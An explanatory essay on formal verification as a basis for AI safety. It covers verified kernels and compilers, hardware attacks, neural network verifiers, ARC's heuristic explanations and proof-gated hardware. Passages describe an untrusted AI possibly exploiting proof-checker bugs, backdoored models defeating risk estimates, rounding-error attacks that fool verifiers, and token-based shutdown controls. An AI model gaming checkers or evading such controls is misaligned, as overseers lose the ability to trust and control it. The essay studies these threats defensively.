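In a distributed system, several computers exchange messages to do a job together, such as storing a database. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. It found 16 bugs from three sources, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results.

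- **Specifications.** A specification may promise too little or too much. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, raises the question of whether a system executes a request at most once. If the specification doesn't require this, a payment server that charges a customer twice can still pass.
- **Verification tools.** In one case the tool that ran the checks reported success when the prover had crashed, so it could have accepted an incorrect program.
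- **Unverified surroundings.** Ordinary code known as a shim connects the verified program to the operating system, the disk and the network. If the proof assumes that no message arrives twice and the shim passes on duplicates, the verified program may fail.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none, as Faria (2017) pointed out. Three research systems are too few to estimate how often verified software fails, but the study suggests that testers should look first at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

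A more recent experiment had a similar result. The blogger at kirancodes.me gave an AI agent a weekend to attack a compression program verified in Lean, another proof assistant. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original data. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the agent did find two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside every compiled Lean program.

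The theorem also does not cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor never produced, and a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged could satisfy it.

### Spectre, Meltdown and Rowhammer

Even a verified kernel with verified start-up code would need a chip that works as its model describes. In a discussion of Linux kernel vulnerabilities, Coopersmith (2026) recalled that formal proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, because processors behaved differently from the models.

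Spectre exploits the way a processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. An attacker who times later memory accesses can work out what the processor fetched, and from that deduce a secret. Meltdown leaves similar traces of memory that the attacker's program has no permission to read.

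Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips. Rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, so an attacker can change data without any instruction that writes to it.

The seL4 proof is still correct despite these attacks, but, as with the faulty heater, it assumes something that isn't true of the machine under attack.

Spectre and Rowhammer do different damage. Spectre leaks secrets without changing the program's results, so functional correctness can still hold. The seL4 model has no clock, so its confidentiality theorem covers only information that moves through memory and registers. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the model doesn't capture every channel through which information can leak. Rowhammer is worse for the kernel because it can corrupt the kernel's own data. After that, "all bets are off", as Heiser puts it, and no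 theorem applies.

Researchers can extend the model to cover timing, and Heiser reports work on this. Rowhammer is harder to include. A model that allowed any bit to flip at any moment would cover it, but no kernel could meet its specification in that model, because a flip might change the kernel's own instructions. Engineers would need memory that resists the attack or a trustworthy limit on how many bits can flip, and both require evidence about physical chips.

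### Bugs in proof checkers

A proof checker is also a program, and a soundness bug can let it accept a proof of something false. Coq's developers keep a public list of such bugs found in Coq. Designers limit the risk by allowing only a small core of the checker to create theorems. The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method, but the core must check every step. Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4, works this way and can also export a proof for a separate, small program to check.

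The proof of the step from C to machine code provides less assurance because it also relies on the automated solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, as the seL4 Foundation acknowledges. The Foundation still advises anyone worried about the proof to worry first about the hardware and start-up code, and the failures so far support that advice.

The advice may be less reliable when an untrusted AI writes the proof. People who try to prove something false usually get stuck and discover their mistake. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find a bug in the checker instead. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for trusting proofs from a powerful AI therefore depends on a checker that withstands deliberate attack. Checking each proof with a second, independently written program would help, since a false proof would have to pass both.

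### Grades for verified software

On the scales in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, seL4 and CompCert reach W3, because people wrote their models of programming languages and processors by hand and experts can read them in full. W4 would require a proof that the models follow from physics, and nobody has derived a processor's behaviour, including its timing and memory faults, that way. CompCert doesn't reach W5 either, although its theorem relates one language to another, because the PowerPC bug shows that the result still depends on how a real processor works.

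The seL4 and CompCert specifications both belong at S3. The seL4 specification is very detailed but covers only the kernel's behaviour. A program running on seL4 may still do harm with the access it legitimately has, and CompCert will faithfully compile a malicious program. The integrity and confidentiality theorems add valuable properties, but seL4 still falls short of S6, which requires comprehensive coverage.

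The verifiers rate highest. Both theorems establish a failure rate of zero within their models, which meets V9. The seL4 proof down to the C code and the CompCert proof also reach V10, because people wrote them and other people can follow them, although that can mean reading 3,500 pages. The automated step from seL4's C code to machine code stays at V9. The three distributed systems also fit W3 and S3, and their verifiers reach V9 or above when the tools work.

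A grade of W3 is easy to overrate. Any expert could examine the assumption about cache operations that the seL4 team listed in 2009, but the kernel's violation of it was not fixed until 17 years later.

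## Proofs about trained neural networks

People wrote seL4 and CompCert line by line, so the proofs could follow the reasons behind each line. Training instead adjusts a neural network's parameters, which may number in the billions, until the outputs are good enough, and afterwards nobody can usually say what any one parameter is for. But a trained network is still a fixed formula, so researchers can prove facts about its output for every input in a chosen region.

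### A network with two neurons

In a common type of network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using fixed weights, and then applies a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the general verification problem as showing that no input in a given set leads a given network to produce an unsafe output, where the set of unsafe outputs is also given.

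Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = max(0, a − b) − max(0, a + b)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of possible values at each step. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Since a + b lies between 0 and 2, so does the second neuron's output. Therefore y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is sound, but too weak to prove the specification. The first neuron outputs 1 only when a is 1, and the second outputs 0 only when a is 0, so the two can't happen together. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it treats the two outputs as independent, even though both depend on a.

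A better method carries formulas forward instead of ranges. The second neuron's input is never negative, so its output is simply a + b. The sign of a − b is unknown, but the straight line (a − b + 1)/2 is never below max(0, a − b) anywhere in the region. Replacing the neuron with this line gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 − (a + b) = 1/2 − a/2 − 3b/2 ≤ 1/2.

Both methods are forms of bound propagation, in which a verifier carries bounds through the network layer by layer. Many tools represent these bounds with a shape called a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as a central point plus a set of directions, with limited, independent movement along each. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a direction, so the zonotope preserves the connection between them.

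To finish the proof, we split on the sign of a − b:

- If a is at least b, then y = (a − b) − (a + b) = −2b, which is at most 0.
- If a is less than b, then y = 0 − (a + b), which is also at most 0.

Branch-and-bound alternates between these two steps. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound is too weak, it splits the region, computes a bound for each part, and drops the parts that meet the specification. For the specification "y is at most 0.6", the straight line is enough without a split. For "y is at most −0.1", the search would eventually try a = b = 0, where y is 0, and report this as a counterexample.

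A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. If we cut the square of possible inputs into 10,000 small squares with sides of 0.01 and apply interval arithmetic to each, we can prove only that y is at most 0.01. Splitting on one neuron gave the exact answer with two cases, but a network with n neurons of unknown sign may need 2ⁿ.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

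Checking every combination of neuron signs in one of these networks would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that avoids checking most sign combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it, and the property holds if the search rules out every input. It represents each neuron by two variables, one before the ReLU and one after, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation while it fixes violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. In the experiments, many neurons turned out to be irrelevant to the property being checked.

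Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never advise it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. These properties concern the networks' advice, so proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a world model of how aircraft fly and how the intruder may turn.

The running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In the 2026 competition for such tools, three verifiers answered all 186 of the same queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and the winner often needed only about two seconds. Part of this gain comes from graphics processors, which the winning methods use heavily. The verifiers proved 139 of the queries and, for the other 47, found a specific situation in which the prototype breaks the rule.

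### What the 2026 competition settled

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 30 sets. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

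The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the sets show what kind of network and property this covers:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs covered by each proof | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Rings of states around a target | 80 | 68 | 12 |
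| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the rephrasings of one sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of positions and speeds | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image with slightly changed pixels | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | One image with slightly changed pixels | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | One image with 1 to 150,528 changed pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 |

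Most of the image problems concern robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. Robustness is popular partly because engineers can specify it exactly. But it doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that labels every image "cat" is robust.

Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. One of the networks in the competition sorts small colour photographs into ten types. It classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would still classify 66.0 per cent correctly if each pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8 steps, classified only 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, the verifier stopped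 without an answer after 1,000 seconds on 5 per cent of the images.

Nobody has formally verified the verifiers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool made 955 such errors because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN made one. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers directed an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to write it in two months.

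A clean record is limited evidence that a tool is correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers and penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. It came tenth in the main track, with ten wrong answers on other problems, but the scoring can't show which explanation is right. The problem set excluded images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to expose.

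Two other problem sets address this weakness. In one, the organisers built each network from a logical formula, so they know every answer in advance. In the other, the designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and α,β-CROWN made its only error on this set. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Coq and Isabelle do for the software in the previous section.

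### The distance to language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. Language models are also harder to verify because they are transformers, which multiply computed values by one another, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformers in the competition were deliberately small, with two or three layers, and the best undisputed result left 77 of 200 problems unresolved.

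*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. The certificates depend on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the rate was 54 per cent, but some certificates were unsound. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed the unsound certificates in all the cases tested. This result falls short of a proof because the multiplier was chosen for passing those tests and is only as reliable as they are.

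GPT-2 turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, and the certified region consists of small changes to such numbers. Although the region contains infinitely many points, it may include only one prompt that anybody could type, because a region this small probably contains no other real token.

A specification such as "never explain how to make a nerve agent" covers every possible prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only run the model, without looking inside, must in the worst case try every sequence. The number of sequences grows exponentially with length, so such a verifier could never finish even for prompts of 100 tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all the sentences a small grammar produces. It also rejects the popular shortcut of limiting how quickly the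 model's output can change as its input changes. Such a limit applies to distances between lists of numbers rather than between meanings, becomes looser with every layer, and would prevent the sharp changes of attention that the model needs for exact tasks.

One of the sentence classifiers in the competition must recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers collected rephrasings of each question, used a language model to convert each rephrasing into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the rephrasings of that question. A proof then covers every point in the box. But the box may leave out rephrasings that nobody collected, and the language model that produces the numbers is part of the trusted base. The classifier got at least one point wrong in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of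 larger models. This is a realistic use of the technique at its present scale, provided that a proof about the filter is not mistaken for a proof about the larger model.

### Rounding errors

The proof about the two-neuron network used exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A large network adds up millions of numbers, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders.

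Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify. MIPVerify is a complete verifier, meaning that in principle it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The attack has three steps:

1. Dim an image until the verifier only just accepts it as robust. A reduction in brightness of less than one part in ten million would then make the verifier reject it.
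2. Ask the verifier for the altered image that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to this altered image, within the permitted range, until rounding errors tip the answer over.

Jia and Rinard tested networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, using several implementations from PyTorch. They found images that the networks misclassified even though the verifier had ruled out such images. They also proved that any continuous network has images on the borderline of robustness if it gives a robust answer somewhere and doesn't always give the same answer, so better training can't remove them.

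These failures occur extremely close to the boundary, where a randomly chosen photograph would hardly ever land, but they matter when someone is looking for them. Jia and Rinard also showed that an attacker who supplies the network itself could choose weights that make another verifier, CROWN, certify it falsely. A company that accepted outside models on the strength of such a certificate would be exposed to this attack.

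One remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property. If rounding can change y by at most 0.0001, a proof that y never exceeds −0.0001 in exact arithmetic ensures that the computed value never exceeds 0. Proving that limit on the rounding error requires a model of the software and the chip. Jia and Rinard call for verifiers that include such a model. They also mention the alternative of using networks that calculate with whole numbers and don't round in this way.

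Progress since then has been partial. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but Ladner and colleagues write that many verification algorithms still implicitly assume exact arithmetic. They changed the competition's rules in 2026 because the old ones allowed a small tolerance in the conditions, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Under the new rules, the organisers run each counterexample through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is accepted, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. A tool could therefore lose points for proving something that is true in exact arithmetic. This seems the right choice, since the aircraft will run the program. But the check shows only what happens on that version of the program and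 that type of processor.

### Specifying the vehicle instead of the camera

For ACAS Xu, engineers could write down what the network should do. Nobody can do this for a network that recognises pedestrians, because it would take a formula for distinguishing images that show a pedestrian from all other possible images, and such a formula would make the network unnecessary.

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry built much of their Verified AI agenda around this problem. They propose to specify the system as a whole, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. An engineer may be unable to define correct perception, but can easily define a collision as the distance between a car and a pedestrian reaching zero.

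Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Its camera can see a pedestrian from 40 metres away and takes ten pictures per second, so the car moves 1 metre between pictures. As soon as its detector reports a pedestrian, the car brakes fully until it stands still. It therefore stops in time if the detector reports the pedestrian in at least one of the 30 pictures taken before the distance falls to 10 metres, even if it misses the pedestrian in the other 29. The specification for the whole vehicle thus requires much less of the detector than always being right.

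Engineers call such a requirement a contract between components, and they use contracts to divide one large proof into smaller ones. Perception networks have no specifications of their own, so Seshia and his co-authors developed techniques that infer the contracts from the specification of the whole system. Their 15 principles also include replacing each network in the proof with a simpler model, using formal methods in training, and monitoring the system while it runs.

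Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how this might work for a self-driving car. The specification is a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. The world model describes other road users, the weather and the time of day, using both hand-written and learned models. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption is about to fail, a simpler backup system takes over, which has to meet only a small core of safety rules. This is a sensible way to plan for errors in the world model, but it works only for errors that a monitor can detect in time.

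Someone must still show that the detector meets its contract, which is stated in terms of pedestrians and pictures. The definition of a pedestrian has moved from the specification into the world model, which must describe the pictures a camera takes when a pedestrian is present. Engineers can test the detector on recorded pictures, but this gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

Another way is to replace the camera with a second network. One of the VNN-COMP problem sets does this for an aircraft that uses camera images to steer along a taxiway. A generator network takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings, and produces an image, which the steering network takes as input. Together they form one network with four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, each of which is to determine whether the steering stays within a margin of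 a simple linear rule. A proof for the combined network covers every image that the generator can produce, but not conditions missing from those images, which might include a wet taxiway at dusk.

The drone controller in the table above involves a similar substitution. Its designers wanted to prove stability, meaning that the drone returns to its target from anywhere in a certain region. This depends on how the drone moves, so they trained a small network to approximate its physics and joined it to the controller. The 68 proofs hold for this approximation and apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate. Someone would have to establish a sound limit on its error.

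A car that never leaves the garage satisfies a whole-vehicle specification that only forbids hitting people. The specification must also require the car to reach its destination, and someone then has to decide how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in safety.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Bound propagation treats a network as a large formula and doesn't use any knowledge of how it works. If researchers know how a network arrives at its answers, they may be able to write a shorter proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find this out. Researchers can also use it to extract a network's method and rewrite that method as ordinary code that engineers can verify.

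In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 151 small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. They tried 102 proof strategies. Each strategy yields a lower bound on accuracy, the fraction of all possible lists for which the network gives the right answer.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The most direct proof runs the network on all of them and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but each number added to the list multiplies the computation by 64.

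A proof can be much shorter if it uses the network's method. These transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. So a proof can group lists by their largest number, their second-largest number and the number in the last position, from which the network directs its attention. This gives at most 64³, or 262,144, groups. For each group, the proof assumes the least favourable values for everything else, and counts the group only if the network is still right. The proof is shorter but gives a lower bound, because some lists that the network gets right belong to groups that the proof can't count.

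Gross and colleagues found this trade-off across their strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds and required more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, those based on an understanding that matched the network more closely gave better bounds. This suggests that proofs could be useful beyond safety, as a way to measure how good an explanation of a network is. Many explanations sound plausible, but a false one should lead to a poor bound.

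The main obstacle was noise. The weights of a trained network follow a pattern only approximately, and the remainder has no structure that a short proof could use. The proof therefore has to assume that all the errors add up in the same direction. Suppose the output is a sum of 100 terms and the explanation predicts each to within 0.01. The total error could be as large as 1, but if the errors are independent and average out to zero, it is typically no more than about 0.1. This gap grows with the number of terms, and large networks have very many. Short proofs gave weak bounds even for networks that only find a maximum, so the experiment leaves it doubtful whether compact proofs can be extended to language models.

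### Heuristic explanations instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, draws the more radical conclusion that researchers could stop asking for proofs if proofs fail because they must allow for every possible coincidence. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes reasoning that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. The result is a best estimate, which later arguments can raise or lower.

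The first estimate for the camera and laser scanner from the section on grading is that both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. That estimate leaves out fog. If fog is present for 1 per cent of pedestrians, and each device misses one pedestrian in 20 in fog, both miss the same pedestrian about 25 times in a million. Other connections between the devices' failures may be found later, and there is never a guarantee that the estimate accounts for all of them.

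We can also apply the method to the two-neuron network. If a and b are random numbers between 0 and 1, then a − b has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. If we assume that a − b follows a bell curve, the first neuron's average output is about 0.163. The second neuron's average output is exactly 1. So we estimate that the average of y is −0.837, and the true value is −0.833. We didn't need to sample inputs or split them into cases. But we have no proof that the error is small, and we can't determine from the estimate whether y ever exceeds 0.

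ARC hopes to use such explanations to estimate the probability of very rare disasters, which ordinary sampling would miss, and to notice when a model behaves as usual for an unusual reason. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two estimation methods on small transformers. One searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. The other, which is closer to ARC's programme, extrapolates from the model's internal values. Both did better than plain sampling, but the search did better than the extrapolation, which was a discouraging early result for ARC's programme.

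Neyman's *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) states ARC's central assumption precisely. It considers circuits that turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. In a random circuit, each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so this should happen about 2ⁿ times (about a thousand times for n = 10). If it never happens in a particular circuit, that is very unlikely to be an accident. The conjecture is that every circuit in which it never happens has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program accepts, while for 99 per cent of random circuits the program accepts no explanation. The explanation need not be a proof, because the program may be wrong about the remaining 1 per cent. No one knows whether the conjecture is true. If it is false,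 some networks may behave in strikingly regular ways that no short explanation accounts for.

ARC also chose a more practical goal that year. Its progress update *Competing with Sampling* (2025) proposes that a method based on a network's structure should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This makes the programme easier to judge, since anyone can compare the accuracy of the two methods.

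*AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks that ARC published as a challenge, shows how much work remains. The networks all have fewer than 1,500 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood a network with 32 parameters, but they had failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. Verifiers routinely prove facts about networks with millions of parameters, although those facts concern small regions around single inputs, whereas ARC wants to explain a network's behaviour on all its inputs.

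The case for ARC's approach depends on what causes failures. If they arise from unlucky combinations of unrelated errors, presuming independence gives reasonable estimates of their probability, and a proof would be needlessly cautious. If they come from a backdoor, or from a model that behaves badly only in special circumstances, the errors are connected by design. The estimate is then far too low until someone finds the connection, which an attacker will have tried to hide. A sound bound still holds in these cases, though it may be too loose to be useful.

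### Grades for proofs about networks

| Approach | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of a single network | W5 for the formula, W3 at most for the running program | S3 | V9 if the tool is sound |
| Verified AI | W3, with learned parts at W1 or W2 | S3 | V9 for proved parts, lower for tested ones |
| Compact proofs | W3 | S3 | V9 |
| Heuristic explanations | W3 | S3 so far | No clear level, below V8 |

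A theorem about only a network's inputs and outputs needs no world model, so it is rated W5, like the rule about the heater's "off" signal. A claim about the program on board an aircraft needs a model of rounding, and is rated W3 if people wrote that model and experts can audit it. If the verifier ignores rounding, the assumption that rounding doesn't matter is left implicit, and the claim is rated W0. Compact proofs and heuristic explanations also depend on an assumption about how often each input occurs. The example with lists of numbers assumed that every list was equally likely, which is easy to audit but would be wrong for most real uses.

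In Verified AI, parts of the same system's world model get different grades. Hand-written models of brakes and roads can reach W3, but the generator that replaces the taxiing aircraft's camera and the network that imitates the drone's physics are trained black boxes at W1. The proof about a whole vehicle relies on every part of its world model.

All four approaches have S3 specifications, but these differ greatly in value. For example, "slightly changed pixels don't change the answer" and "the car never hits a pedestrian" are both S3. Verified AI would reach S6 if its rulebook could cover everything people expect of a driver.

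The verifier grades depend on the tool as well as the method. Sound bound propagation gives V9, but scoring a point in VNN-COMP does not establish that grade. One participant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches further, and reports a proof if every output it finds stays within the limits. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox would belong around V6, although it answered all 60 of the taxiing problems correctly. The GPT-2 certificates are also below V9, because their soundness depends on a multiplier chosen by testing.

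Heuristic explanations fit the scale worst. They produce an estimate without a guarantee, and the estimate need not approach the true value with more computation. A strict reading of the scale puts them at V0, below a handful of ad hoc tests. That seems too harsh for a method that may one day detect failures too rare for any test to find, but it correctly reflects that nobody can yet say how wrong the estimate might be.

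## Provably compliant software and hardware

Verifiers can't yet prove much about large trained networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would mostly avoid the need for such proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, they expect deployed powerful AI systems to consist mainly of ordinary code. AI would write this code together with a proof that it meets its specification, and powerful computers would run only code that came with such a proof.

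### Code that carries its proof

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. The recipient of a program first publishes a specification. The supplier then sends the program with a formal proof that it meets the specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the supplier or the network that delivered it. Early uses were modest, such as proving type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another.

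Suppose a company sends a new heater controller to a building whose computer stores the 50-degree limit and the ranges for heating and cooling. The computer checks the two-case proof and installs the controller. If an attacker changes the threshold from 46 to 49 in transit, the proof no longer holds for the code, because 49 + 3 = 52, which is over the limit. The computer then rejects the controller.

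Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of producing provably compliant code into four tasks: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving it correct. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions. AI would write the code and the proof, work that took the seL4 team about 22 person-years.

They are hopeful partly because a long proof can often be split into shorter ones. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidate proofs, a search for a 40-symbol proof has to cover about a trillion candidates, while separate searches for two 20-symbol proofs cover only about two million in total. But finding the right place to split the proof can be the hardest part.

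### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Hardware is also provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification. Examples would be a lock that opens only for the correct key, or a graphics processor that runs only proof-carrying code. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it lets a device act, and a "provable meta-contract" controls how people may change such rules, for example by a vote. *Provably safe systems* proposes starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then moving on to the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

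Some of the proposed rules are easy to write, but each relies on a physical component:

- A program could expire on a fixed date. This needs a clock that nobody can set back.
- A processor could work only inside a certain area. This needs a position receiver that can't be fooled by false satellite signals.
- A processor could need a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, who could shut an AI system down by withholding them. This needs a processor that nobody can rewire to run without tokens.

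An attacker may also open the case. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest detecting this with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the readings indicate tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys, and a laboratory machine might also destroy any dangerous material inside. They point out that attackers could disable a machine by deliberately setting off its sensors. Because a single sensor can be hacked, they would compare readings from several.

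Manufacturing is another weak point. They cite a chip with a hidden capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's intended design would not reveal the capacitor, because the design doesn't include it. They would also need proofs about the factory and the chip's journey to the user. Chip designers already prove some parts of a processor correct, such as the division circuit, but still rely on simulation and random tests for the whole.

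### Proofs that start from physics

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the aim is to make harm impossible according to the laws of physics. Proving this would require connecting those laws to the behaviour of an actual lock or chip, which Tegmark and Omohundro list among their unsolved challenge problems. They suggest approximating each device as a computation, then proving how large the approximation error can be.

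Physics itself lacks some of the connections. Omohundro cites molecular chaos, the assumption that particles about to collide in a gas move independently. Physicists use it to derive the behaviour of gases from the motion of particles, and experiments support it extremely well, but he thinks nobody can yet justify it formally in general. He would add such assumptions as axioms. He also warns that a powerful AI might control matter precisely enough to violate them, although he thinks this unlikely. Rowhammer is a modest precedent, because it makes memory cells violate the model that programmers relied on.

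Knowing the fundamental laws also doesn't mean we can calculate with them. In an online discussion of these proposals, one participant argued that a computer with unlimited power could use the known laws to calculate the correct freezing point of water. Real computers are far less powerful, so a practical proof has to use higher-level models whose accuracy engineers have checked by experiment.

### Turning a network into a program

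AI could write verifiable code directly, or researchers could extract it from a trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that extraction need not reduce performance. Networks learn well because a small change to a parameter has a small effect on the error, so training can improve them gradually, whereas a small change to a program usually breaks it. But after training, the network is only one of several ways to run the method it has learned, and ordinary code might run that method just as fast.

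Tegmark describes a small demonstration with Ziming Liu in *Provably Safe AI*. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers (its hidden state) forward, to add binary numbers. An automatic method then turned it into a Python program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, explain the method, which they call MIPS:

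1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Look for clusters among the hidden states. For binary addition, about 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, as two bits would. One bit is the digit to write down and the other is the carry.
4. Find short formulas for how the bits change at each step, and write them as a program.

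Tegmark and Liu then translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds numbers of any length correctly. Such a proof can use induction, like the one for the heater, to show that after every step, the number written so far plus the value of the carry equals the sum of the two numbers read so far. For example, to add 3 (011) and 1 (001), the program starts from the right, writes 0 and carries a 1 worth 2, so 0 + 2 = 1 + 1. At the next step, it writes another 0 and carries a 1 worth 4, so 0 + 4 = 3 + 1.

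The result can be safe even if the extraction method is unreliable. If the method produces a program that adds incorrectly, the proof will fail. The proof is about the extracted program, which people will run instead of the network.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple tasks on lists of whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs directly, solved 30, and the two together solved 43. Michaud and colleagues had excluded any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the result shows how often extraction works after successful training. The networks were far smaller than a language model.

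Addition is an unusually favourable case because everyone knows what the right answer is. A pedestrian detector extracted from a neural network would be easier to read than the network, but nobody could prove it correct without a definition of a pedestrian. Tegmark hopes to separate the algorithms in a language model from the facts, which he believes take up the vast majority of its parameters. Engineers could then prove properties of the algorithms, but a correct algorithm would still give wrong answers if it used a wrong fact.

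### What should a DNA synthesiser refuse to make?

A DNA synthesiser receives a sequence of letters and builds the corresponding molecule. *Provably safe systems* would not let such a machine operate without a proof of safety, but "safety" could mean several different things:

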